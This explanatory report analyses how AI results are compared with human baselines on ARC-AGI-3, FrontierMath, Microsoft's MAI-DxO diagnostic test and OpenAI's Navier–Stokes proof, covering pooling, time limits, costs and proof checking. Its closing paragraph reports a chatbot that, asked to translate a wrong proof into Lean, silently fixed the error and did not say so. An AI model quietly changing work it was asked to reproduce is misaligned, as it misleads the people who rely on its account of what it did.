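
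It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were to the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that companies' models had probably learned from large numbers of puzzles like those in the first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's code for colours without having been told it. A company could also generate thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. ARC Prize tried to guard against this by giving the private games different rules from the public ones, but a model trained this way would still be better prepared than a person walking into the test centre.

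ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In April it presented its human data as proof that AI had not reached AGI. After Astra's result, it declined to conclude that AI now had, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". These positions are consistent, because a system that fails at simple games ordinary people can learn lacks some human ability, but a system that masters them has shown only the abilities the games require. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and a player who makes a mistake can usually try again.

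## Several human scores from one contest: FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of hard, unpublished mathematics problems. In March 2025, Epoch held a one-afternoon contest to find out how well people do on it. The human score ranged from 19% to 52%, depending on the method of calculation, and the AI model's score was higher than some of these figures and lower than others. Today's models score far higher, so the contest is now mainly of interest for how a human baseline can vary.

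### Eight teams and one model

Epoch sorts the problems into tiers. Tier 1 is roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 graduate level and Tier 3 research level. A program can check the answers, which are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so guessing almost never works.

Epoch AI brought about forty people to MIT and divided them into eight teams of four or five. Participants had to show exceptional ability, for example through a PhD or a very strong record in student competitions. The teams had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but couldn't use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. The comparison model was OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium reasoning setting, with one attempt per problem.

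Seven of the problems were "general" ones that a strong undergraduate could approach. Epoch matched the other sixteen to the experts' fields of topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It did this to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, since a model's knowledge covers more branches of mathematics than any person's. Epoch acknowledges that this choice favoured people. It thought AI was very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark, where breadth of knowledge counts.

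### A typical team, the best team or everyone

Epoch published the percentages below, and the numbers of problems follow from them.

| Who | Problems solved | Share of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| Best team | 6 | 26% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 8 | 35% |

Write *s* = 1 if team *j* solved problem *i*, and 0 if it didn't. The average and the pooled score are then

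$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{23}\sum_{i=1}^{23}\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}s_{ij}\right) \qquad \text{pooled} = \frac{1}{23}\sum_{i=1}^{23}\max_j s_{ij}$$

Comparing o4-mini with the average score tests whether it does better than a typical team of this kind, and it narrowly did. It lost to the best team, which is the closest equivalent to Anthropic's comparison of its model with the best candidate on its hiring test. The pooled score shows how many problems at least one team solved.

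Pooling the eight teams' results gives people eight attempts at each problem, while the model gets one. But no team had experts in all four advanced fields, so the average score is lower partly because teams lacked knowledge that people on other teams had. Epoch AI therefore thought the fair human score on these problems was between the average and pooled scores, at around 20% to 30%.

Together, the eight teams solved eight of the 23 problems, and no team solved any of the other fifteen. If each team had had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, they would together have solved about 19 problems, or 81% (1 − 0.81⁸). The teams gave 35 correct answers in total, so on average more than four teams solved each of the eight problems.

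Pooling several attempts raises a model's score too. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of the benchmark in one run, 43% in at least one of eight runs and 46% in at least one of 32. If eight attempts had raised o4-mini's score by the same proportion, it would have solved about seven contest problems instead of five. The people solved eight, so the contest might have been close to a draw with equal numbers of attempts.

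The human teams gained more from pooling their results than GPT-5 did, perhaps because knowledge varies between teams but not between runs of one model. Combining different models doesn't add much variety either. Epoch combined all its runs, from many models, and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Most of those had been solved by more than one group of runs. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, the only model with web search, which solved 14 problems that no other model solved. Epoch's usual set-up for models has no web search, so the contest teams probably had a useful tool that o4-mini lacked.

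### How much five problems can show

One problem is worth 4.3 percentage points, and the model led the average team by 0.6 of a problem. If it had failed one more problem, it would have scored 17% and finished behind the average team.

The usual standard error for a score *p* on *n* problems is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.217 \times 0.783}{23}} \approx 0.086$$

or almost nine points. A 95% confidence interval suited to small samples (the Wilson interval) runs from 10% to 42%. That is the range for o4-mini's success rate on a large supply of similar problems, if these 23 were a random draw from it. Every human score in the table lies inside.

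Comparing the teams and the model problem by problem is more informative, because both attempted the same problems. The pooled teams solved three problems that the model didn't, and the model solved none that all the teams missed. If each of those three disagreements had been equally likely to favour either side, people would have won all three one time in eight, so even the pooled lead could easily be luck.

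Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved exactly the same five problems as o4-mini. This makes it less likely that o4-mini's score was due to good or bad luck, but the number of problems is still small.

### Adjusting for difficulty

The contest was harder than the benchmark it was meant to represent. Tier 3 made up 70% of the contest and 40% of FrontierMath as it then stood. Epoch therefore calculated a success rate for each tier and combined the rates in the benchmark's proportions:

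$$\text{adjusted score} = 0.2\,s_1 + 0.4\,s_2 + 0.4\,s_3$$

Here *s₁* is the share of Tier 1 problems solved, and so on. The adjustment changes how much each contest problem counts.

| Tier | Problems in the contest | Weight of the tier | Weight of one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 3 | 40% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 16 | 40% | 2.5% |

After the adjustment, the average team scored about 30% and the pooled teams 52%. Epoch used these two figures to estimate that the most informative human baseline for FrontierMath was between 30% and 50%.

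Epoch AI doubted the adjustment because it predicts that o4-mini would score about 37% on the full benchmark, while the model's measured score was 19%. Epoch AI suggests that the contest's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems may have been easier than most problems in those tiers.

Chance could also account for much of the gap, since three Tier 2 problems carry 40% of the weight. Five solved problems give 37% only if one is from Tier 1, two are from Tier 2 and two are from Tier 3. If the model had missed one of those two Tier 2 problems, its adjusted score would have been 23%, close to the measured score.

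By the same arithmetic, the teams' pooled score must have come from all four Tier 1 problems, two from Tier 2 and two from Tier 3. (The only other combination that comes near 52% has no Tier 1 problems in it, and the teams had solved everything that the model solved, including at least one from Tier 1.) So the three problems that the teams solved and the model didn't were all at undergraduate level. On the sixteen advanced problems, which Epoch had picked to suit the experts present, the forty people together solved the same two as the model.

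This weakens the case for pooling to supply missing specialists. Pooling brought in specialists, but in 4.5 hours they did nothing that o4-mini couldn't do.

The adjustment can also reverse the result. The average team scored slightly below the model on the problems that both attempted, but its adjusted score of 30% is well above the model's measured 19%. If the adjustment inflated the human scores as much as the model's, the average team would have scored about 15% on the full benchmark and the pooled teams about 27%. These figures are rough, but they are probably more comparable to the model's 19% than the adjusted 30% and 52% are.

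### Twelve minutes a problem

A team that took the problems one after another had less than twelve minutes for each. A team of five that split them up had 22.5 hours of labour in total, or about an hour per problem. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

An hour is a short time for one of these problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field multiple hours, and the hardest take multiple days. If each problem takes four hours of labour, a team of five can finish five or six in the time allowed, and the best team finished six. The time limit alone might therefore explain most of the human score. Epoch expected people to do substantially better with more time, as they did on METR's research tasks.

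The prizes gave teams a reason to try, though not exactly to raise the score that Epoch reported. First place paid $1,000, second $800 and third $400, and the other participants received $150, so a team with no hope of third place earned the same however many problems it solved. Epoch AI's announcement, *FrontierMath competition*, had listed a prize pool of $10,000, which is consistent with these amounts if each member of a winning team received the full prize.

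The contest ranked teams by points. A general problem earned one point and an advanced problem two, and teams earned an extra point for each of the five categories in which they had a correct answer. A team that solved five general problems would therefore earn six points, as would a team that solved two advanced problems from different fields. But the percentages count problems solved, so the first team would score 22% and the second 9%. Teams that worked on advanced problems to earn more points would have lowered the human score without playing badly.

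Undergraduates also made up about half of most teams, and the Boston area has few specialists in analysis, a major branch of mathematics. The human scores would surely have been higher with more experts, more time and larger rewards, but we can't tell from the contest by how much.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

An AI-assisted review later flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI, which released a corrected version in June, counts errors in 42% of the problems.

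In 2025, both the contestants and the model could have lost points for correct answers. If eight of the 23 contest problems were faulty and nobody could score on them, the average team solved 4.4 of the remaining 15 (29%), the model 5 (33%) and the pooled teams 8 (53%). All the scores go up, but their order stays the same. The order could change if somebody's correct answer was marked wrong because of an error in the key, and one such answer would be enough because the average team and the model are only 0.6 of a problem apart.

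### Current scores

Epoch's contest report predicted that AI would unambiguously pass the 30% to 50% range by the end of 2025, which was a few months too early. The best single run Epoch had seen by October 2025 scored 29%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50%, the top of the range, for GPT-5.4 Pro in spring 2026.

Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected problems in Tiers 1 to 3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch had meanwhile added a harder Tier 4, for which professors and postdocs developed each problem from weeks of research. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private Tier 4 problems (97.6%). These included the one problem that no AI had solved before, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, so the pooled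 score for AI on Tier 4 is now 100%.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and their solutions, which no contestant had. That access doesn't seem to explain the high scores. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the others (52% against 42%), but in Tier 4 it scored lower on them (25% against 55%). Fable 5 comes from a competitor of OpenAI.

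No human score from the contest is still above these results. The highest, the adjusted pooled score of 52%, comes from the uncorrected problems, so it needs some allowance for their errors. If a third of the problems had been impossible to score on, and the teams would have done as well on those as on the rest, the score would rise to 78%. It would pass Fable 5's 87% only if every error in the full 42% of problems had cost the teams the point. The score would then be 90%, which is hard to believe and still below Astra's score on harder problems.

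The contest did not measure what people could do with weeks instead of an afternoon. There is also no natural limit to how many people can be pooled, and a large enough pool would include the people who wrote the problems, each of whom had worked out an answer. The human score would then be close to 100%, apart from the writers' own mistakes. Current models are superhuman at FrontierMath in the sense that a single model does better than eight strong teams combined under contest conditions. Nobody has tested them against a specialist for each problem with unlimited time.

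The pooled score can never be lower than the best team's, and the best team's can never be lower than the average. A model that beats the pooled score in a single attempt has therefore also beaten the best team and the average, so the choice of measure doesn't change the conclusion. *Soohak* (2026), a newer mathematics benchmark, used five human teams ranging from olympiad medallists to published researchers. One model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved more of its 79 test problems than all five teams combined. *Soohak* still advises caution about the comparison, because the teams had a time limit while the models had a limit on the amount of text, and there is no way to convert one into the other.

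o4-mini fell between the average and the pooled score, where the choice of human baseline decides the winner. For a result like that, "AI beats mathematicians" and "mathematicians beat AI" are equally easy to write, and a reader needs the number of attempts on each side and the number of problems to see how little separates them.

Epoch's newest benchmark offers no choice of human scores. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. Because the problems were chosen for being unsolved, the pooled score of all the world's mathematicians was zero, and even GPT-6 Astra's 3% was higher.

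## Doctors with and without reference works: Microsoft's diagnostic system

In Microsoft's first comparison of doctors with its diagnostic system, in 2025, the doctors had no access to the internet, textbooks or colleagues, whereas the teams in Epoch's mathematics contest could search the internet. The doctors correctly diagnosed about 20% of a set of very hard cases, and the system about 80%. In a second comparison, which Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, doctors could consult reference works and scored 36%, against the system's 83%.

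Microsoft's diagnostic system is called MAI-DxO, short for Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator. Microsoft's claim is mainly about quality, measured by correct diagnoses. The company also claims that the system spends less on medical tests than doctors do.

### A case in steps

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests doctors and AI systems on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects such cases because they are difficult and instructive. Participants start with two or three sentences about the patient. They can then ask questions and order tests until they name a diagnosis, which ends the case.

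A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it specifically. If the player orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case. In early trials it answered "not available" instead, from which players could infer that they were on the wrong track. Physicians checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

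OpenAI's model o3 scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The best versions of MAI-DxO in 2025 also ran on o3, so the model was scoring its own diagnoses. But Microsoft's physicians re-scored 112 diagnoses, half of them made by humans, and disagreed with o3 on only five, four of which they thought o3 had scored too strictly.

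Each case also has a total cost. A visit costs $300 and lasts until the player orders tests, regardless of how many questions the player asks. Tests cost what a large US health system charged for them in 2023.

### One model in five roles

MAI-DxO is a harness that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates it after each finding.
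- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could rule it out.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that are just as informative and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

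The panel then agrees whether to ask, test or diagnose. The first two roles follow the logic of Bayes' rule. Suppose diagnosis A has a probability of 60% and B has 40%, and a test comes back positive in 90% of patients with A and 15% of patients with B. After a positive result, the probability of A is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.15} = 90\%$$

and after a negative one it is 15%. A test that is positive in 90% of patients with either disease would leave A at 60% whatever the result, so it isn't worth paying for.

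*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (字母榜, 2026) retells an example from the *Science* paper. A patient had fallen repeatedly for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. With MAI-DxO, it linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit. It identified scurvy as a possible cause, and a vitamin C test confirmed the diagnosis.

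### The closed-book round

For the 2025 comparison, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Together, the 21 physicians gave 764 diagnoses on the 56 newest cases. They had no time limit, but Microsoft asked them to complete as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

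Medical Economics noted that the physicians worked alone, without textbooks, peers or AI tools. Nori and colleagues banned searches because the cases are online and a search could turn up the answer. They also wanted to measure the physicians' own ability, without help from AI summaries in search results.

The last column of the table divides the average bill by the accuracy.

| Player | Accuracy | Bill per case | Bill per correct diagnosis |
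|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 | $14,900 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 | $5,600 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | $10,000 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | $3,000 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | $5,800 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 | $8,400 |

The AI scores cover all 304 cases, but the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 that the physicians were given, so their lead is, if anything, larger than the table shows. The most accurate physician scored 41%, less than GPT-4o, which was already an old model.

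Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), gave the system's accuracy as up to 85%, "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". The arithmetic is right, but the phrase "experienced physicians" leaves out that they were generalists working from memory. The headline *Microsoft’s AI Is Better Than Doctors at Diagnosing Disease* (Park, 2025) left out even more, although the line below it mentioned that the cases were difficult.

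### Adding textbooks and the internet

In the *Science* study, generalists scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with them, according to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026). The 22% is close to the 2025 figure of 19.9%, so the cases and the marking had probably not become much easier for people. The rise to 36% therefore seems to have come mostly from the references, or from something else that changed with them.

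Time may be one such change, because a doctor who looks something up also spends longer thinking about the case. If different doctors worked with and without references, those with references could have been better doctors to begin with. With internet access, a doctor could also find the published case and get the diagnosis without working it out, which is why Microsoft banned searches in 2025. That would make references look more useful than they are in a clinic, where nobody has published the answer.

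Even if the references account for all of the doctors' improvement, they closed only 14 points of a 61-point gap. The ban on references had exaggerated the system's lead, but it wasn't the main reason for it. Compared with doctors who could use references, the system was still more than twice as accurate, down from four times as accurate.

The headline comparison also lacks a doctor who uses an ordinary AI model. This matters because most of the system's accuracy comes from the model inside it, as figures from Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, show:

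| Model | Cases | Alone | In MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | hard | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | hard | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | hard | 72% | almost 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | emergency | about 85% | about 85% |

With a short, simple prompt, GPT-5 alone scored more than twice as high as the doctors with references. A doctor who consulted it would probably have scored well above 36%, though perhaps below GPT-5 if the doctor sometimes overruled its correct answers.

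Models may also have seen some of the cases in training. Most of the 56 newest cases came out after the training data ended for the models tested in 2025, and MAI-DxO did about as well on these cases as on the older ones. GPT-5.5 was released in April 2026, so it could have seen every case in training. But on its own it did worse than GPT-5, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the high scores.

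### Generalists on specialists' cases

Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) warned that the doctors "weren't specialists working together on difficult cases". A hospital would normally bring in such specialists for patients like these. Nori and colleagues give the example of an undiagnosed cancer, where a primary care doctor's job is to form a first suspicion and refer the patient to an oncologist, who arranges the advanced tests. Microsoft's test doesn't allow referrals, so a generalist gets no credit for knowing which specialist to call.

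An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the cases fall evenly into ten specialties, and each specialist solves 80% of cases in their own field and 20% of the others. One specialist facing all the cases alone scores 26%. A hospital scores 80% if it always sends patients to the right specialist, and 62% if it does so only 70% of the time. The same doctors could therefore score far below MAI-DxO or roughly equal to it, depending on whether they can refer patients to each other. Pooling the generalists' answers, as Epoch did with its teams, wouldn't add the specialists' knowledge.

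Nori and colleagues reply that no doctor can master all of medicine, while a language model combines a generalist's range with specialists' depth. They ask whether researchers should compare such systems with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. The answer depends on how the system will be used. Someone in a remote clinic with one doctor and no specialists nearby would benefit from a system that outperforms that doctor. A large teaching hospital needs to know whether the system outperforms its team, which neither comparison tested.

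The emergency cases are better evidence against the objection that Microsoft chose cases unsuited to generalists. They came from a large database of emergency admissions and were more typical of everyday medicine. The physicians scored 47% and the system 80%, according to 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The system's lead was still 33 points, down from 47, so rare diseases that only a specialist would recognise can't explain all of it. However, the physicians were primary care doctors and other generalists, and emergency doctors would be the natural baseline for these cases.

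A separate *Science* study from April 2026 had a similar result. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI outperforms human physicians on emergency diagnoses*, OpenAI's o1 found the exact or a very close diagnosis more often than two physicians did on 76 emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two physicians are a very small baseline, but o1 was also much weaker than GPT-5.

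### What the bill measures

The bill in Microsoft's test is an unusual measure of effort. It counts what a diagnosis would cost the patient or insurer, whereas most comparisons in this report count the time or money spent by the person or machine doing the task. Running the model added only about 15 cents per case in 2025. (Сизов describes the bill as the cost of running the AI, which is a mistake.)

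Including the bill is sensible, because otherwise a player could order every available test. It also shows an advantage of the MAI-DxO harness. In one case from the preprint, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. With the harness, it first asked the patient about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a blood test, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

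The highest accuracy and the lowest cost come from different versions of the system. The version that scored 85.5% in 2025 ran several panels independently and used another to choose the final answer, much like best-of-n. It spent 2.4 times as much per case as the physicians. The version with a budget spent 19% less than the physicians and scored 79.9%. Both versions spent less per correct diagnosis than the physicians did.

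That last measure is also flawed, because it rewards cheap guessing. A player who spends $300 per case on a few questions and guesses right 5% of the time pays $6,000 per correct diagnosis, less than the most accurate version of MAI-DxO does. The best evidence for Microsoft's claim is therefore the version with a budget, which spent less than the physicians and was much more accurate.

Microsoft repeated its claim about costs in 2026. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports the researchers' finding that diagnosis costs less when MAI-DxO plans the tests than when doctors do. By Сизов's figures, diagnosing a hard case with GPT-5 alone cost about $8,400, and MAI-DxO cut that by about $3,000. That leaves about $5,400, well above the physicians' $2,963 in 2025. Unless doctors spent much more in the second round, the saving must again come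 from a cheaper version than the one that scored 83%.

Measuring cost in dollars also leaves out much of what patients care about. Nori and colleagues list pain, risk and waiting for results among the omissions. A biopsy and a scan could have the same price, and the simulation returns both results immediately.

### From simulated patients to "medical superintelligence"

Microsoft announced the second study under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Сизов reports that the company defines medical superintelligence as the ability to outperform the strongest human-led health systems in reasoning and coordination at every stage of care. Individual generalists diagnosing simulated patients fall far short of this standard. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the result a step towards medical superintelligence, a more modest claim than the title might suggest.

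Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, criticised older multiple-choice tests, saying that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary". Microsoft's test is a clear improvement, but it still begins with a short summary. The Gatekeeper also answers in clinical language and, unlike a real patient, never forgets, misunderstands or leaves out something embarrassing.

The published cases also include no healthy patients, so they can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 patients at a clinic have a serious illness. A system that correctly diagnosed 83% of them would find about 17. If it also wrongly diagnosed a serious illness in 5% of the other 980, it would raise 49 false alarms, and about three out of four of its serious diagnoses would be wrong.

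The American Medical Association (AMA) had made a similar objection to a different paper a month earlier. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla had surveyed hundreds of studies of AI in medicine for the AMA's own journal, *JAMA*. They concluded that AI already surpasses doctors at five basic tasks, including questioning patients, diagnosis and managing chronic disease. For the thinking part of medicine, they expected AI alone to give better care than doctors would, whether or not the doctors used AI.

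Landymore (2026), in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming*, reports that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objected that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that others contradicted the conclusion. One of these, published in *Nature* in February, found that most patients struggled to get the expertise they needed from chatbots. Whyte wants doctors to stay in charge of any care plan that uses AI.

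Graders can mark simulated cases without knowing who produced each diagnosis, so blinding isn't really the weakness of a simulation. Patients' difficulty with chatbots is a stronger objection, and it applies to Microsoft's study too. A system may reason better than a doctor from the Gatekeeper's precise answers and still do worse with a frightened patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter. A survey of hundreds of studies doesn't remove this problem if many of them share it.

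Microsoft now plans to test MAI-DxO on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. Lapid reports that testing will start in the emergency waiting room with triage, deciding who needs care most urgently. According to Сизов, patients will receive their usual care, including specialist consultations, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will then compare its recommendations with the doctors'.

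This design fills two of the gaps, because the patients will be real and the doctors will have their usual colleagues and tools. If the researchers also follow the patients until the correct diagnosis is clear, they can find out who was right when MAI-DxO and the doctors disagreed. They won't learn whether patients would recover better with the system's advice, since it won't affect treatment. That would take a trial in which doctors received the advice for only some patients, chosen at random.

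## Research problems solved in hours or days

In Microsoft's comparison, doctors and the diagnostic system worked on the same kind of cases. An open research problem has no such control group, so the speedup in a headline tends to be the years the problem stayed open, or the years a laboratory spent on it, divided by the hours an AI system ran. Whether the result is right, whether it is new, and whether the two times measure the same work are separate questions. A correct and important result can come with a meaningless time ratio, as happened in September 2026.

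### 88 hours on a 90-year-old problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they always have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a *singularity*, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model had found a singularity in about 88 hours. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Unleashed 10,000 AI Agents on a 90-Year-Old Maths Problem* (2026) gave the number of agents and the age of the problem in its headline.

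With *u* for the fluid's velocity, *p* for pressure and *f* for an outside force, the equations are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u - \Delta u + \nabla p = f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. The first is easy to satisfy if any force is allowed, since you can pick a flow, calculate the left-hand side and call the answer *f*. It is hard to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while *f* stays smooth.

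The agents' solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) explain how to build a collapsing vortex that nearly solves the equations but leaves an error that also becomes infinite. In *Part II* (2026), they add rapidly oscillating pulses that carry momentum in the directions needed to cancel most of the error, then make repeated corrections that shrink the rest until only a smooth force is left. The top speed grows at least tenfold each time the time left before blowup shrinks by a factor of 100.

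The theorem is correct and new. OpenAI released a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem settles the problem as the Clay Institute worded it, which allows an outside force. Most experts had been working on the version without one, which is still open. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that version.

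### A hundred years of agent time

Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours add up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous machine time, which is longer than the 90 years in the headline.

This is an upper estimate. OpenAI gives 10,000 agents only as an order of magnitude, and it moved agents over from other problems during the run. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports "as many as" 10,000. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text) on this problem, which would average 41 tokens a second for each of 10,000 agents. If the model writes faster than that, either the agents spent part of the time waiting or running code, or fewer than 10,000 were working.

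NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing cost 6 to 10 million dollars, based on OpenAI's prices for its best public model. If a year of a mathematician's time costs 200,000 dollars, that money would pay for 30 to 50 years of work. No one can say whether that work would have produced the proof, but the AI clearly used a lot of resources to finish sooner.

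The 88 hours also leave out most of the AI's failed attempts, while the 90 years include every failed human attempt. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others, using about 300 billion tokens in total, and moved its agents to Navier–Stokes when that problem looked most promising.

### What the 90 years measure

A problem's age is calendar time, which passes at the same rate whether nobody or a hundred people are working on it. Suppose an average of ten mathematicians spent a quarter of their working time on this question over the 90 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, they would have spent 450,000 hours on it, about half of the agents' total. An average of 50 mathematicians would have spent 2.25 million hours, two and a half times the agents' total. Nobody has counted the hours mathematicians actually spent, so it isn't clear which side put in more.

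The calendar ratio also depends on where the human clock starts.

| Start of the human clock | Years until 2026 | Divided by 88 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Leray's work in 1934, rounded as in the headline | 90 | 9,000 |
| The Clay Institute's prize in 2000 | 26 | 2,600 |
| Luis Martínez-Zoroa's dissertation in 2021 | 5 | 500 |
| Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge's project | about 1 | 100 |

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives the history behind the last two rows. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, recalls that ten years ago nobody believed Navier–Stokes had a singularity. Opinion was starting to shift because of a 2013 result by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Martínez-Zoroa, Córdoba's student, then developed a way to produce singularities with a carefully designed outside force.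 By 2023 he and Córdoba had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the Clay problem requires a smooth force, and theirs wasn't.

Buckmaster (New York University) and Alpöge (Anthropic) started on this approach about a year before OpenAI's run, using AI models throughout. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, they had a proof for the Euler equations by 15 August 2026.

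It is harder to say how much the agents took from this work. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but Lei and Ren describe a different mechanism. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method stacks ever finer layers of oscillation, each amplified by the flow beneath it, whereas OpenAI's pulses supply momentum that a collapsing vortex lacks. Lei and Ren connect the pulses with older human techniques, including convex integration, which also uses oscillations to produce a required average effect. So Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa probably influenced the agents' choice of target more than the details of the proof. That influence was still large, because most people in the field had been ignoring the force.

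OpenAI's researchers steered the run too. They gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that would prove smoothness, and other groups the versions that would disprove it. When other agents solved a version of the Euler problem, the researchers passed that solution to the Navier–Stokes groups, and later used a coding agent to collect and share each group's best ideas. They had started the run because of a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. On Anthropic's hiring test, a hint that a better answer existed was enough to get a model past the point where most people stop.

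Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about his approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies having seen the pair's work before its release, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

The closest thing to a human baseline comes from work on the Euler equations, which took Buckmaster and Alpöge most of a year and nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents about 50 hours, or roughly 5,000 agent-hours. OpenAI's result is also stronger because it requires no outside force. But Buckmaster and Alpöge used older AI models for most of that year, so this compares a new AI system with two people who had weaker AI. They also haven't published their hours, so a speed ratio would be little better than a guess.

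### Checking the proof and understanding it

An open problem has no accepted result until somebody checks the proof. For this one, the clock looks like this:

| Stage | Time since the first agents started |
|---|---|
| Proof found | 88 hours |
| Lean version complete and checked | 105 hours |
| Public release | one week |
| First half of a readable account | within a month |
| Second half | about two months |

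Seventeen hours is very fast for a check of this kind. Bailey (2026) recalls in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* that Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof took months of painstaking work to verify. The version Wiles submitted in 1993 contained an error, which he and Richard Taylor repaired before publication in 1995, so a timing that ended with the 1993 submission would have been for a faulty proof.

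People still have to confirm that the statement in the Lean code is the one mathematicians care about. Lean also checks only the code, not the 166-page manuscript that OpenAI published alongside it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show how much a written proof and its Lean version can differ. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a simple fact about a cubic polynomial and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot corrected the proof's factorisation without saying so and returned a valid proof.

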